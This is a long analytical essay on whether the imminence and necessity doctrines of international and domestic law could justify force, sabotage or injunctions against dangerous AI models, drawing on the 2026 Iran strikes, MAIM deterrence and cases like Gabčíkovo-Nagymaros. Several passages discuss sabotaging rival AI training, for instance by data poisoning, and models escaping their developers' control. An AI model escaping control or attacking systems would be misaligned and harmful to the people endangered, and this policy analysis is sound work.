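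This time the Americans did mention imminence, though only to redefine it. Ambassador Michael Waltz wrote in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) that any analysis of the threat's imminence "must account for" the regime's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct". He began with the seizure of the US embassy in 1979. Finucane replied that these acts, however horrific, did not give the United States a right to use force that still applied 47 years later. A long record of violence is relevant to Bethlehem's second and third factors, the probability of an attack and the pattern behind it, but it is only weak evidence of whether an attack was near.

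The evidence on that point was weak. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said shortly before the war that Iran was "not enriching right now". The director of the National Counterterrorism Center resigned on 17 March and wrote that Iran "posed no imminent threat to our nation". According to DAWN (2026), an advocacy group, Pentagon officials told congressional staff on 1 March that Iran had not been planning to strike American forces unless Israel attacked first.

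DAWN also applied Webster's formula literally, arguing that weeks of military build-up alongside three rounds of talks were incompatible with a necessity that left "no moment for deliberation". The build-up is weaker evidence than DAWN thinks, because a prudent government may spend weeks preparing against an attack it hopes will never come. The talks are stronger evidence against necessity, because Omani mediators expected technical discussions to continue the following week, so there was apparently still a choice of means.

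Finucane cites reports that the timing of the attack depended on a chance to kill Khamenei. If those reports are accurate, there was a closing window, but it depended on one man's whereabouts. Critics of the last-window reading had warned about almost exactly this.

On 21 April the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, gave a different legal justification, writing that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". He argued in a legal opinion, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), that an armed conflict with Iran had been going on since at least June 2025 and that the ceasefire had only paused it for negotiations. He maintained that a state in a continuing conflict does not have to show before each new operation that another attack is imminent. He took this point from Egan, who had made it about armed groups.

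Finucane had already attacked this theory when it appeared in the March letter. He argued that the existence of an armed conflict determines which rules govern the fighting, not whether either country was entitled to start it. The US defence secretary had also announced in June 2025 that the strikes had ended the "12-day war". Also, if a ceasefire can leave a conflict open for eight months, a government that has once fought an enemy may never need to satisfy the *Caroline* test against it again. The administration had trouble keeping to the theory. A later article in Just Security points out that on 2 May, less than two weeks after Rubinstein's opinion, Trump notified Congress that the hostilities begun in February had "terminated".

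Although Rubinstein disclaimed imminence, he defended the last-window reading in a footnote and took it further than Bethlehem or Wright had. He argued that no state should have to wait until a declared enemy has a nuclear missile ready to launch, and that the last effective chance to defend a population from such a regime would come "before it obtains a nuclear weapon and the ability to attack with it". This is nearly the reverse of the American position on Osirak in 1981, which was that the capacity to destroy another state was not enough to justify force. On Rubinstein's argument, the prospect of that capacity may be enough if the government acquiring it is openly hostile. Force on that basis looks very much like force to prevent a threat from materialising, which Wright had ruled out.

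Other governments were divided, unlike in 1981, when they were unanimous. Canada and Australia supported the strikes (All Israel News, *Western nations largely express 'concern' but offer only lukewarm support*). Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, rejected "unilateral military action", and Norway stressed that the war was illegal. Britain at first refused to let the United States use its bases for offensive operations, but later allowed strikes in defence of partners in the region (ECFR's *War over law* describes all three responses). China called for an immediate halt. Russia, then in the fifth year of its invasion of Ukraine, condemned an "unprovoked act of armed aggression" (The Republic).

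International lawyers were less divided than governments. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Restrain Becomes Complicity* called it widely acknowledged that the attacks were illegal and that an Iranian nuclear attack had been "not even near imminent". Even Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, who were more sympathetic to the attackers, looked beyond the ordinary rules. In Just Security, they discussed whether breaking the law may sometimes be ethically justified, and whether the law can forbid a state to protect itself from an existential threat. *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, a reply in Just Security, disputed their suggestion that other governments' failure to condemn the war might support a new exception for "self-preservation".

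That suggestion matters because customary international law develops from what states do and what they accept as lawful. If states stay silent through enough wars, Rubinstein's footnote could become a rule, and a government worried about a rival's AI project would then find it useful. But their silence in 2026 is weak evidence that they have accepted the use of force against a capability. Some governments probably only wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington, and the United States had told them that its case did not depend on imminence.

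## Whether a foreign AI project could justify force or sabotage

If sanctions under IEEPA failed to stop a dangerous foreign AI project, the United States would be left with persuasion, sabotage or force. Some American writers predict that governments will choose sabotage, and a few argue that it would be justified.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They predicted that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed, because the rival might use it to invent weapons that made nuclear deterrence useless, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They expected other powers to try to disable the project first, by means ranging from covert interference with training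 to physical attacks on data centres. Since every power would know this, none would dare to seek dominance through superintelligence. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on acting before a rival can attack, rather than on retaliation as nuclear deterrence does. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The paper proposes that governments tell one another what would provoke sabotage, begin with mild measures, and allow some inspection of data centres. Its main candidate for a red line is "intelligence recursion", AI research done entirely by AI systems, because it could quickly turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

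Three researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, responded within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Mazarr argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks it would be dangerous, since each side would be watching for a critical moment that nobody knows how to recognise. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without MAIM, which is a fair point about the causes of war but doesn't establish a right to start one.

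MAIM is mainly a prediction that states will sabotage one another, which can be correct even if the sabotage is illegal. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, writing that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war" and that threatening sabotage can be "a proportionate and justifiable response". But the UN Charter's test for self-defense is an armed attack, and seeking overwhelming military superiority, as the United States has for decades, is not itself an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change. The law might change too, but a government that acted now would have to justify itself under the present rules.

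The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the right of self-defence in Article XII and adds that it "may require pre-emptive actions", including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes. Its parties would agree not to treat these actions as aggression. That might work as consent between them, although lawyers dispute how far a state can consent to force in advance. But a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that hasn't joined it, and a government determined to build superintelligence would have good reason not to join.

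### The Caroline test and an unfinished model

Suppose a government is about three months from finishing a powerful AI model. A rival neighbour's spies have obtained test results showing that an early version can break into radar and missile-warning systems like the neighbour's own, and the finished model could probably disable them. The neighbour considers bombing the data centre. Under the *Caroline* test, it would have to show that an attack by its rival was imminent and that nothing milder than bombing would stop it.

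The test results are good evidence of what kind of attack is possible. Many governments accept that a cyber operation can be an armed attack if its effects are comparable to those of bombs or missiles, and blinding a country's defences before an invasion could well qualify. But the rival has only built the means of attacking. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, considered a similar question in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, based on a 2024 book chapter. They concluded that China's development of AI was "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were discussing AI research in general. A model known to defeat American radar would be a harder case because the possible attack would be graver, even though no one had shown that it was coming.

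If the neighbour fears that the rival will lose control of the model, there may be no attacker, because the harm could happen without any government or armed group wanting a war. A state that carelessly let a model escape might be responsible for the damage, but carelessness is not ordinarily an armed attack. Self-defence therefore fits only one of the two dangers behind MAIM, that the rival keeps control of its model and uses it against others.

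Test results also don't show whether the rival's leaders intend to use the model that way. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot trust a rival's assurances, and that powerful nations will see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. Frightened governments may well reason this way, but they would be inferring an intention to attack from the ability to attack, which the United States refused to do when it condemned the bombing of Osirak. Military orders that included the model in an invasion plan, or recent attacks on the same neighbour, would be much better evidence of intent.

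There is little public evidence of such a plan in the actual contest between the United States and China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Mazarr writes that, by most accounts, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model.

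Imminence is also hard to establish. In the example, the model will be finished in three months, but an attack might come years later or never. A real government could seldom estimate even the finishing date so well. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), imagines American officials noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Governments can just as easily underestimate a rival. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior officials in Washington said that it had surprised them.

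A strike is hard to justify whether the final stage of development is fast or slow. Arnold worries about a breakthrough that takes only days, which might be over before a rival could confirm it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, on most projections, AI systems doing their own research would need months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals plenty of time to disrupt the project. If so, rivals would also have time to negotiate, impose sanctions and improve their defences, and Webster's formula allows force only when there is "no moment for deliberation". A shorter estimate makes action more urgent but leaves less time to find out whether the danger is real.

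The best argument for striking early is that a model able to disable a country's defences might also disable its means of retaliating. A government that waited for the attack would then have no way to respond, so the last-window reading seems to fit this case better than most. But the argument depends on the model being as powerful as the neighbour fears. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the leading country would be far enough ahead to dominate the others. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", and unevenly across fields. If he is right, the neighbour will have trouble showing that any particular month is its last chance to act.

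The neighbour must also show that it has no choice of means. But it could patch or disconnect the vulnerable radar, keep backup systems that the model cannot reach, and disperse its forces. Mazarr centres his alternative to MAIM on this kind of resilience, together with American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the leading country reassure its rivals that it wouldn't use its advantage to dominate them. The neighbour could ask for that reassurance before using force.

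These measures might fail against a sufficiently capable model, and so might bombing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think deterrence could slow AI progress but not permanently halt it. They think it is most worth using if strong evidence showed that a catastrophe, or a rival's decisive advantage, was imminent. They also warn that if AI projects became hard to sabotage with cyberattacks, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missiles. An attack that only delayed the model by a few months would be hard to call necessary unless the neighbour could use those months to make itself safe.

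### Sabotage that falls short of force

A government needs to prove self-defence only if it uses force. Corn and Jensen think most cyber operations would probably not count as force, including data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it performs badly. It is unclear when operations that cause physical damage count as force. Many lawyers say that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, was a use of force, but no government has said so. Spoiling a training run resembles data poisoning, whereas making a data centre's cooling fail until its chips burned would resemble Stuxnet.

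Sabotage below that line may still break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters that each state may decide for itself. Corn and Jensen conclude that carefully designed sabotage need not break this rule, though it might if the United States meant to dictate China's actions. MAIM has much that purpose, because the threat is supposed to make a rival give up a project. A secret operation that merely slowed the rival down would be easier to defend, but a developer who put the failed training run down to bad luck wouldn't learn to stop. (Hendrycks and Khoja think the general risk of sabotage can deter even when nobody knows who is responsible.)

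Governments also disagree about intrusions that don't coerce anyone. According to Lawfare, France and the African Union, which represents 55 states, hold that any unauthorised access to another country's computer systems is illegal, whatever its effects. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said in 2018 that he saw no such specific rule. On the French view, nearly every cyber operation in MAIM would be illegal, and the victim could respond with countermeasures. If a government threatens to escalate to a missile strike, the threat itself is illegal under the Charter unless the government would have the right to carry out the strike.

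A state might try to justify the sabotage as a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act that a state may take to make another state stop breaking its obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which courts often treat as a guide to customary law. A countermeasure must respond to an earlier wrongful act, be proportionate, be reversible as far as possible, and not involve force.

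No general rule of international law forbids a state to train a powerful model, so a state that sabotages another's project normally has no earlier wrong to respond to. Corn and Jensen reach a similar conclusion for AI research that does not itself amount to intervention. A government might argue that a reckless project breaches a state's duty not to let its territory be used to harm other states. Under the Commission's articles, however, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. The argument might work after a foreign model has escaped and attacked the government's hospitals, but not while the model is still in training.

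A treaty that limited training would change this, because a party that exceeded the limit would commit a wrong before anybody was hurt. If the rival had hacked into another country's laboratory to steal a model, that country might also be able to take countermeasures, because the intrusion itself would be a wrong, at least on the French view. But it would have to aim its response at ending or repairing that wrong, and could not use the theft as an excuse to cripple the rival's whole AI programme.

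A state that has been wronged may still act unlawfully if its response is disproportionate. In 1989 Hungary abandoned its part of a dam project on the Danube that it had agreed by treaty to build with Czechoslovakia, and in 1992 Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river into a canal on its own territory. The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, held in 1997 that Hungary had broken the treaty. It also held that the diversion was not a lawful countermeasure, because depriving Hungary of a fair share of the river was disproportionate.

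### Necessity and the Danube dams

*Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* is also the leading decision on necessity, a plea that may excuse a state for breaking an obligation even though nobody has wronged or attacked it. Necessity is therefore a more natural argument than self-defence for a government that fears a rival will lose control of its model.

The plea of necessity is now in Article 25 of the Commission's articles. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states it affects or of the international community. A state cannot use the plea if it contributed to the situation, or if the obligation it broke rules the plea out. The Court added that the state is not the sole judge of whether it meets these conditions. That is nearly the opposite of *Martin v. Mott*, in which the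 president's judgement of the danger was conclusive. Even a successful plea only excuses the breach. The state must comply with the obligation again once the peril ends, and it may have to pay for the damage. Hungary accepted that it would owe compensation even if its plea succeeded.

Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build the dams for electricity, shipping and flood control. When Hungary stopped work in 1989, it argued that the project would ruin wetlands and groundwater and endanger the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. The Court applied an earlier draft of Article 25, which set nearly the same conditions.

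| Condition | Hungary's plea | A state that sabotages a rival's AI project |
|---|---|---|
| An essential interest | Met, because the natural environment counts | Probably met, because national defence and public safety should count |
| A grave and imminent peril | Not met, because the dangers were distant and uncertain | Gravity may be provable, but imminence will be difficult |
| The only way | Not met, because Hungary could have added gravel to the riverbed or treated the water, even at greater cost | Doubtful while better defences or negotiations might work |
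| No serious harm to others' essential interests | Not decided | Easier for a short interruption than for the loss of a national AI programme |
| No contribution to the situation | Not met, because Hungary had signed the treaty and asked to speed up the work three months before stopping it | Doubtful for a state that helped start the race |

The last condition could be especially hard for the United States to meet. A congressional advisory commission recommended in 2024 that the country set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI, as Rendall and colleagues note. A government that took this advice and then sabotaged a competitor would have to argue that it hadn't helped create the danger. The contribution has to be substantial, so a country with a modest AI industry could meet the condition more easily.

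The Court held that "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" was not enough, and that imminence means immediacy or proximity, which goes far beyond possibility. But it accepted that a distant peril may be imminent once a state has established that it is "certain and inevitable", however far off. By that standard, a dam that engineers knew would collapse within twenty years could pose an imminent peril today, even if nobody could name the date.

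This looks promising for people who worry about AI, since many of them care more about whether a disaster is coming than about when. Hungary's failure shows how much they would have to prove. Both sides filed large amounts of scientific evidence, and the Court didn't need to decide whose was better. Hungary had repeatedly asked for more studies, and a committee of its Academy of Sciences wanted at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were finished before any reliable forecast. A state that relied on a developer's statement that it could not rule out a dangerous capability would face the same difficulty.

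The Court's reasoning about the reservoir is even closer to the AI case. Much of the danger depended on whether the operators would release water in bursts at times of peak demand. The two countries had not settled the operating rules when Hungary stopped work, so the Court found that the peril was not imminent. The danger from the rival's radar-breaking model similarly depends on decisions that the rival's leaders have not made.

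Forecasts of the technology are not certain enough either. Rendall and colleagues report that 2,778 experts surveyed in 2023 gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect human-level AI within a decade, and a few think it is already here. The shift to earlier dates may be a good reason to take the danger more seriously, but a court would notice how far the estimates had moved.

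A conclusion that depends on several fairly confident judgements can also be doubtful. Suppose the neighbour is 90% sure of each of five things, given that the earlier ones happen: the rival finishes the model, the model works as feared, the rival's leaders order an attack, the neighbour's defences fail, and the attack does grave damage. The chance of all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A sane government would do a great deal to avoid a 59% chance of catastrophe, but a catastrophe with that probability is not "certain and inevitable".

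The Commission's commentary on Article 25 is somewhat less strict, allowing the plea despite some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A court might therefore accept less than certainty about a danger that was close. A plea based on the fear of losing control also does not require predicting what a rival's leaders will decide to do with their model. A state that could prove that a certain kind of training always produces an uncontrollable system would have a strong case that the peril was inevitable once that training began. But so far the evidence consists of incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which show that developers can temporarily lose control of their models. They do not show that developers always will, or that the result must be a catastrophe.

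Even a proven peril would probably not excuse bombing a data centre. Under Article 26 of the Commission's articles, necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states may not set it aside even by treaty, and the ban on aggression is one. Lawyers dispute whether every small use of force breaches such a norm. But the Commission did not intend the plea to cover conduct that the rules on force already regulate, so a government that fails to meet the conditions of self-defence cannot simply call the same attack a necessity. (The Commission thought the *Caroline* raid had really involved a plea of necessity, but from a time when the law on force was very different.)

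States have tolerated force more readily when the target was a hazard rather than another country. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began spilling oil that threatened the coast. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification beyond the extreme danger, and no government protested. But the tanker was already leaking, and the wreck was not in any country's territory.

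The nearest equivalent in AI would be a foreign model that had escaped and was attacking hospitals abroad from servers that its government could not or would not shut down. If another state broke into those servers and switched the model off without damaging anything else, it could plead necessity with some chance of success because, unlike the neighbour with the vulnerable radar, it could point to a harm already under way.

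## Laws under which a danger is imminent before the harm is near

The *Caroline* test is strict because it governs the use of military force in another country. Laws on other subjects use the word "imminent" for dangers that may not hurt anyone for years. Under American waste law, for example, buried chemicals can be an imminent danger today even if they will take a decade to reach a well. A government worried about an AI model would naturally want to use that meaning.

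### Public emergencies in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend some rights temporarily, a step called derogation. Article 15 allows this in wartime or in another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. A state can never suspend the bans on torture and slavery. A state that derogates must tell the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, what it has done and why.

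The word "imminent" entered the law through cases, as it does not appear in Article 15. In *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961), which concerned detention without trial, the European Court of Human Rights defined an Article 15 emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens "the organised life of the community". The French text of the judgment, which is the authentic one, also described the danger as imminent. The European Commission of Human Rights, which used to examine complaints before the Court did, adopted the word in the *Greek Case* (1969), after army officers had seized power in Athens and suspended rights. It held that an emergency must be actual or imminent, and so exceptional that normal measures are plainly inadequate. On the evidence, it found that Greece had faced no such emergency.

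Governments seldom lose on this point. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) gives only one other example of a government losing, a 2021 ruling that Armenia had not shown that demonstrations in its capital threatened the life of the nation. In the cases about Northern Ireland and south-east Turkey, nobody disputed that there was an emergency, because terrorism was already going on.

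*A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2009, was a harder case because al-Qaeda had not attacked Britain when the government took the emergency measures at issue. After 11 September 2001, Britain derogated from the right to liberty so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not deport because they risked torture in their home countries. In October 2001, the home secretary told Parliament that there was no immediate intelligence of a specific threat.

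In 2004 eight of the nine judges who heard the case in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that there was an emergency. One of the eight, Lord Hope, did so even though he thought the attacks were not yet imminent. He saw the existing threat as one emergency and an actual attack as another, graver one that Britain had not reached. He conceded that because terrorists strike without warning, there might never be a time when anyone could call an attack imminent.

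The detainees argued in Strasbourg that no precedent treated "an inchoate fear of a terrorist attack" as enough. The judges, whose reasoning was simpler than Lord Hope's, held that Britain could reasonably fear an "imminent" attack because one might come without warning at any time, and that a state need not "wait for disaster to strike". They relied mainly on what the government knew in 2001, but also cited the London bombings of July 2005 as proof that the danger had been real.

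A government could quote this ruling to support early action against a dangerous model, since a model might also do harm without warning. But Britain had much evidence of a kind that a model test cannot supply. Al-Qaeda had just killed several thousand people and claimed responsibility. British officials thought their country was a particular target because of its close ties to the United States. According to Lord Hope, a significant number of foreign nationals in Britain had both "the will and the capability" to mount attacks, and there was growing evidence that terrorists were preparing to use weapons of mass destruction. Intelligence suggested that more than a thousand people from Britain had attended training camps in Afghanistan over five years. A special tribunal had also examined secret evidence and found that it confirmed the rest.

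A test can show that a model would help a beginner make a biological weapon, but not that any beginner wants one. The Court still required Britain to show that somebody wanted to carry out an attack, though not when the attack would come. A capability finding would therefore count for much more if the police already knew of a group that was looking for such a weapon and had access to the model.

The Court also gave Britain a good deal of latitude in deciding whether an emergency existed, as it generally does with states, although Britain was the only member state to derogate over al-Qaeda. Most of the detainees still won their case. The judges agreed with the House of Lords that the detention scheme was disproportionate and discriminatory, because it applied only to foreigners while the threat also came from British citizens.

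A European government that wanted to pause a model's release might not need to derogate from the Convention under Article 15. The Court first considers whether a measure is lawful under the Convention's ordinary rules, and the rights to property and free expression already have exceptions for the public interest. Derogation would matter for more drastic measures, such as detaining a developer's staff without trial.

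### Danger at work

In American workplace safety law, the test of imminence depends on how long the usual remedy takes. Under the U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings* (2017), a federal judge can act against a danger that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone "immediately or before the imminence of such danger can be eliminated" by ordinary enforcement.

Suppose an inspector finds people working in a deep trench whose walls will probably give way in about two months. The danger counts as imminent if citing the employer, hearing its objections and enforcing a deadline for repairs would take three months, even though nobody expects a collapse this week. It probably doesn't if those steps would take three days. Justice Woodbury made a similar argument about Rhode Island in 1849, saying that a danger allows delay if there is still time to ask for help.

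This is a statutory version of the last-window reading. It is stricter than the one governments have used to justify force, because the injury itself must be likely to come before the ordinary remedy does.

The inspector cannot close the trench. The inspector must warn the workers and the employer, and recommend that the secretary of labor go to court. The judge can then order repairs and keep people out, apart from those needed to remove the danger or shut the work down safely. A temporary order made without notice to the employer lasts five days at most. If the secretary arbitrarily refuses to act, a worker who might get hurt can ask a court to compel the secretary to seek an order. (The National Emergencies Act gives nobody a comparable right to make a president declare an emergency.)

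The rule protects people at their place of work, so it would not cover a model that endangers the public. Copying its wording into an AI law could also make distant harms count as imminent. The United States has no general procedure for dealing with dangerous models, so any harm a model could reasonably be expected to cause, even in ten years, would arrive before ordinary enforcement could prevent it. The test needs a real procedure to compare the timing of the harm with, though a developer's estimate of how long a fix will take might do instead if somebody independent checked it.

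### Waste that does harm later

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, the main US law on hazardous waste, lets private citizens sue over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment". The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Meghrig v. KFC Western, Inc.* (1996). KFC Western, which owned a Kentucky Fried Chicken restaurant in Los Angeles, found petroleum in the soil during building work and spent $211,000 removing it. Three years later it sued the land's former owners, the Meghrigs, to recover the cost.

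The Court ruled unanimously against the company, partly because the danger was over. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that an endangerment is imminent only if it "threaten[s] to occur immediately". Although that wording sounds as strict as Webster's, she added that the law requires "a threat which is present now", even if people do not feel its effects until later. An endangerment means being at risk, so it can begin long before anyone falls ill. The Court did not have to decide how much later the effects could be, because the oil-tainted soil was already gone.

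In 2006 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered mercury that a Mallinckrodt plant had released into Maine's Penobscot River. Mallinckrodt argued that grave harm had to be more likely than not. The judges disagreed and held that a "reasonable prospect" of serious harm is enough if the threat is near-term. In their view, a carcinogen released today is a near-term threat even if it may not cause cancer for twenty years. They relied heavily on the word "may", which Congress had added to a parallel section of the statute in 1980 when it changed "is presenting" to "may present".

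The evidence in Maine was incomplete. The First Circuit said an expert had seen a great deal of smoke, which justified looking for a fire. The order was therefore modest, and required Mallinckrodt to pay for a study of the lower river.

The Tenth Circuit's *Crandall v. City and County of Denver* (2010) shows the limit of this generous reading. Aircraft de-icing fluid can give off hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas, as it breaks down. In 2001, people in an airline lounge at Denver's airport complained of a foul smell and burning eyes, and investigators traced the gas to the fluid. The airport later stopped spraying whole planes at the gates and moved that work to pads further away. Five rounds of air tests then found no gas. An airline employee and a frequent passenger sought a court order in case the airport resumed its old practice.

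The Tenth Circuit accepted that harm may be a long way off. If toxic chemicals from buried waste will eventually seep into drinking water, the endangerment already exists, because the harm can follow if nobody acts. At the airport, though, nobody would be hurt unless the spraying resumed and the new precautions failed. It was not enough that "in the future someone may do something" dangerous with the waste. The court added that a judge could presumably have issued an order if the evidence had shown that the airport would probably resume spraying after the lawsuit and that this might endanger health.

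These cases may not be a reliable guide to interpreting an emergency power. The First Circuit noted that similarly worded provisions in some other environmental laws are titled "Emergency Powers" and that the waste provision is not. It thought Congress had meant the waste provision to offer much more than emergency authority, and it refused to import a stricter meaning from the emergency laws. A president's lawyers who used the waste law to interpret an emergency law would have to explain why the same caution did not apply to them.

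### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The federal government asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to stop it. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction, although he believed that no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

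Warren was concerned that the article could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think it would let a reader build one, since that takes a large, sophisticated industry and a group of talented scientists. He named no country that was waiting to use the article. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb, and he thought that with such a weapon even a delay could matter. His concern is close to what AI developers now try to measure, which is how much a model would help somebody who already has some skill.

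Warren had two legal grounds. The first was the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids disclosing secret data about nuclear weapons with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or "to secure an advantage to any foreign nation". The Act does not require the harm to be imminent, and Warren called the statute the "most vital difference" from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. The second was a constitutional test that two justices had proposed in that case, which required the harm to be grave, direct, immediate and irreparable. Warren found that publication would meet it.

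"Immediate" is hard to apply here because a country that read the article would still have needed a long time to build a bomb. Warren compared the article to a wartime report of troop movements and pointed out that a nuclear war could now start without warning. The comparison is poor. An enemy can sink a troopship the day after learning its route, but how suddenly a nuclear war could start does not affect how long a country would need to build a bomb with help from a magazine article. Publication would, however, have ended the secrecy immediately, and no later order could have restored it.

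Warren gave most weight to what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the magazine from publishing, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but if he wrongly allowed publication, he might help bring about "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This comparison leaves out how likely each mistake was. If annihilation were a million times worse than a wrongful ban, a ban would be justified if it reduced the chance of annihilation by more than one in a million. Warren never estimated that chance, and perhaps nobody could have. With stakes this high, almost any suspicion would justify a ban, so an official could make the same argument about nearly every powerful AI model.

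In June the magazine asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already public. The government had mistakenly declassified two weapons reports, which had been on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, and several publications had printed parts of the idea. Warren refused, holding that the government's mistake had not put the reports in the public domain and that only Morland's article described all three essential concepts accurately and in detail.

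The secret came out three months later, in September, when the *Madison Press Connection*, a local newspaper, printed a letter about the bomb by a Californian computer programmer. The government dropped its case the next day. The magazine's editor put its legal costs at $150,000, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. In October the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal without an opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). Morland's article appeared in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

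The case is therefore weak authority. Its only rulings were a trial judge's provisional ones, which no higher court endorsed, and the injunction only delayed publication by several months. Warren said he would have granted the injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act, but that statement does not bind other judges.

How far does a model resemble Morland's article? The closest match is a model whose weights the developer posts online. Anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot call them back. A model that runs only on the developer's servers is different, because the developer can withdraw it tomorrow, and a harm that can still be stopped is harder to call irreparable. (Any dangerous instructions that users had already obtained would remain with them.)

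A model can also do more than an article. Morland's readers would have needed factories and physicists, whereas a model that can break into a network needs little more than a computer and access to the target. This leaves fewer steps before harm and strengthens the government's argument. The difference is smaller for biological weapons, since somebody still has to do the laboratory work. But the government would need a substitute for the Atomic Energy Act, which covers nuclear data, not dangerous abilities in general.

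A written description of a safeguard bypass is more like the hydrogen bomb article than any hosted model is. A short ban on publishing the description might work, because the bypass may be useless after two weeks if the developer fixes the weakness. By contrast, somebody was bound to work out the hydrogen bomb again, since its physics will never change. The constitutional presumption against stopping a publication would still apply, and the government would have to show that the researchers could not simply agree to wait.

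### A present condition and a path to harm

In all these examples something dangerous already exists, whether a terrorist network, an unsafe trench, mercury in a river or a finished article. There must also be a credible way for it to cause grave harm if nobody intervenes, though the harm may be distant. The harm may depend on a choice that somebody has yet to make, but there should be evidence that the person is likely to make it. Britain had such evidence about al-Qaeda, while the plaintiffs in Denver had none about the airport. *The Progressive* fits this pattern less well because Warren only assumed that some country would use the article, but the magazine was certainly about to print it.

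This standard is much easier to meet than Webster's, but it comes from settings with better checks. A judge had to approve the order before an employer, a polluter or a magazine had to obey it, and could order as little as a study. Under Article 15 a government can act first, but an international court may later hold that it went too far. Those checks make a loose definition of imminence less dangerous than it would be in a statute like the one in *Martin v. Mott*, where the president alone judged the danger.

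The unreleased model would probably not count as an imminent danger even under this easier standard. It can help make a biological weapon, but it is on secure servers and the developer has not decided whether to release it. Like the airport's old way of removing ice, it becomes dangerous only if somebody makes a further decision, and there is no evidence yet of what that decision will be. If the developer announced that the model would go on sale next month with safeguards that had failed in testing, the answer would change, even though the capability finding would be the same.

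Someone worried about theft could reply that the model is more like buried waste, because security tends to fail eventually, just as metal drums rust. That would be a good argument if an inspection had found serious weaknesses in the servers, or if spies were already trying to get in. Without such evidence, anyone making the argument is assuming that the model will leak, which is what they need to prove.

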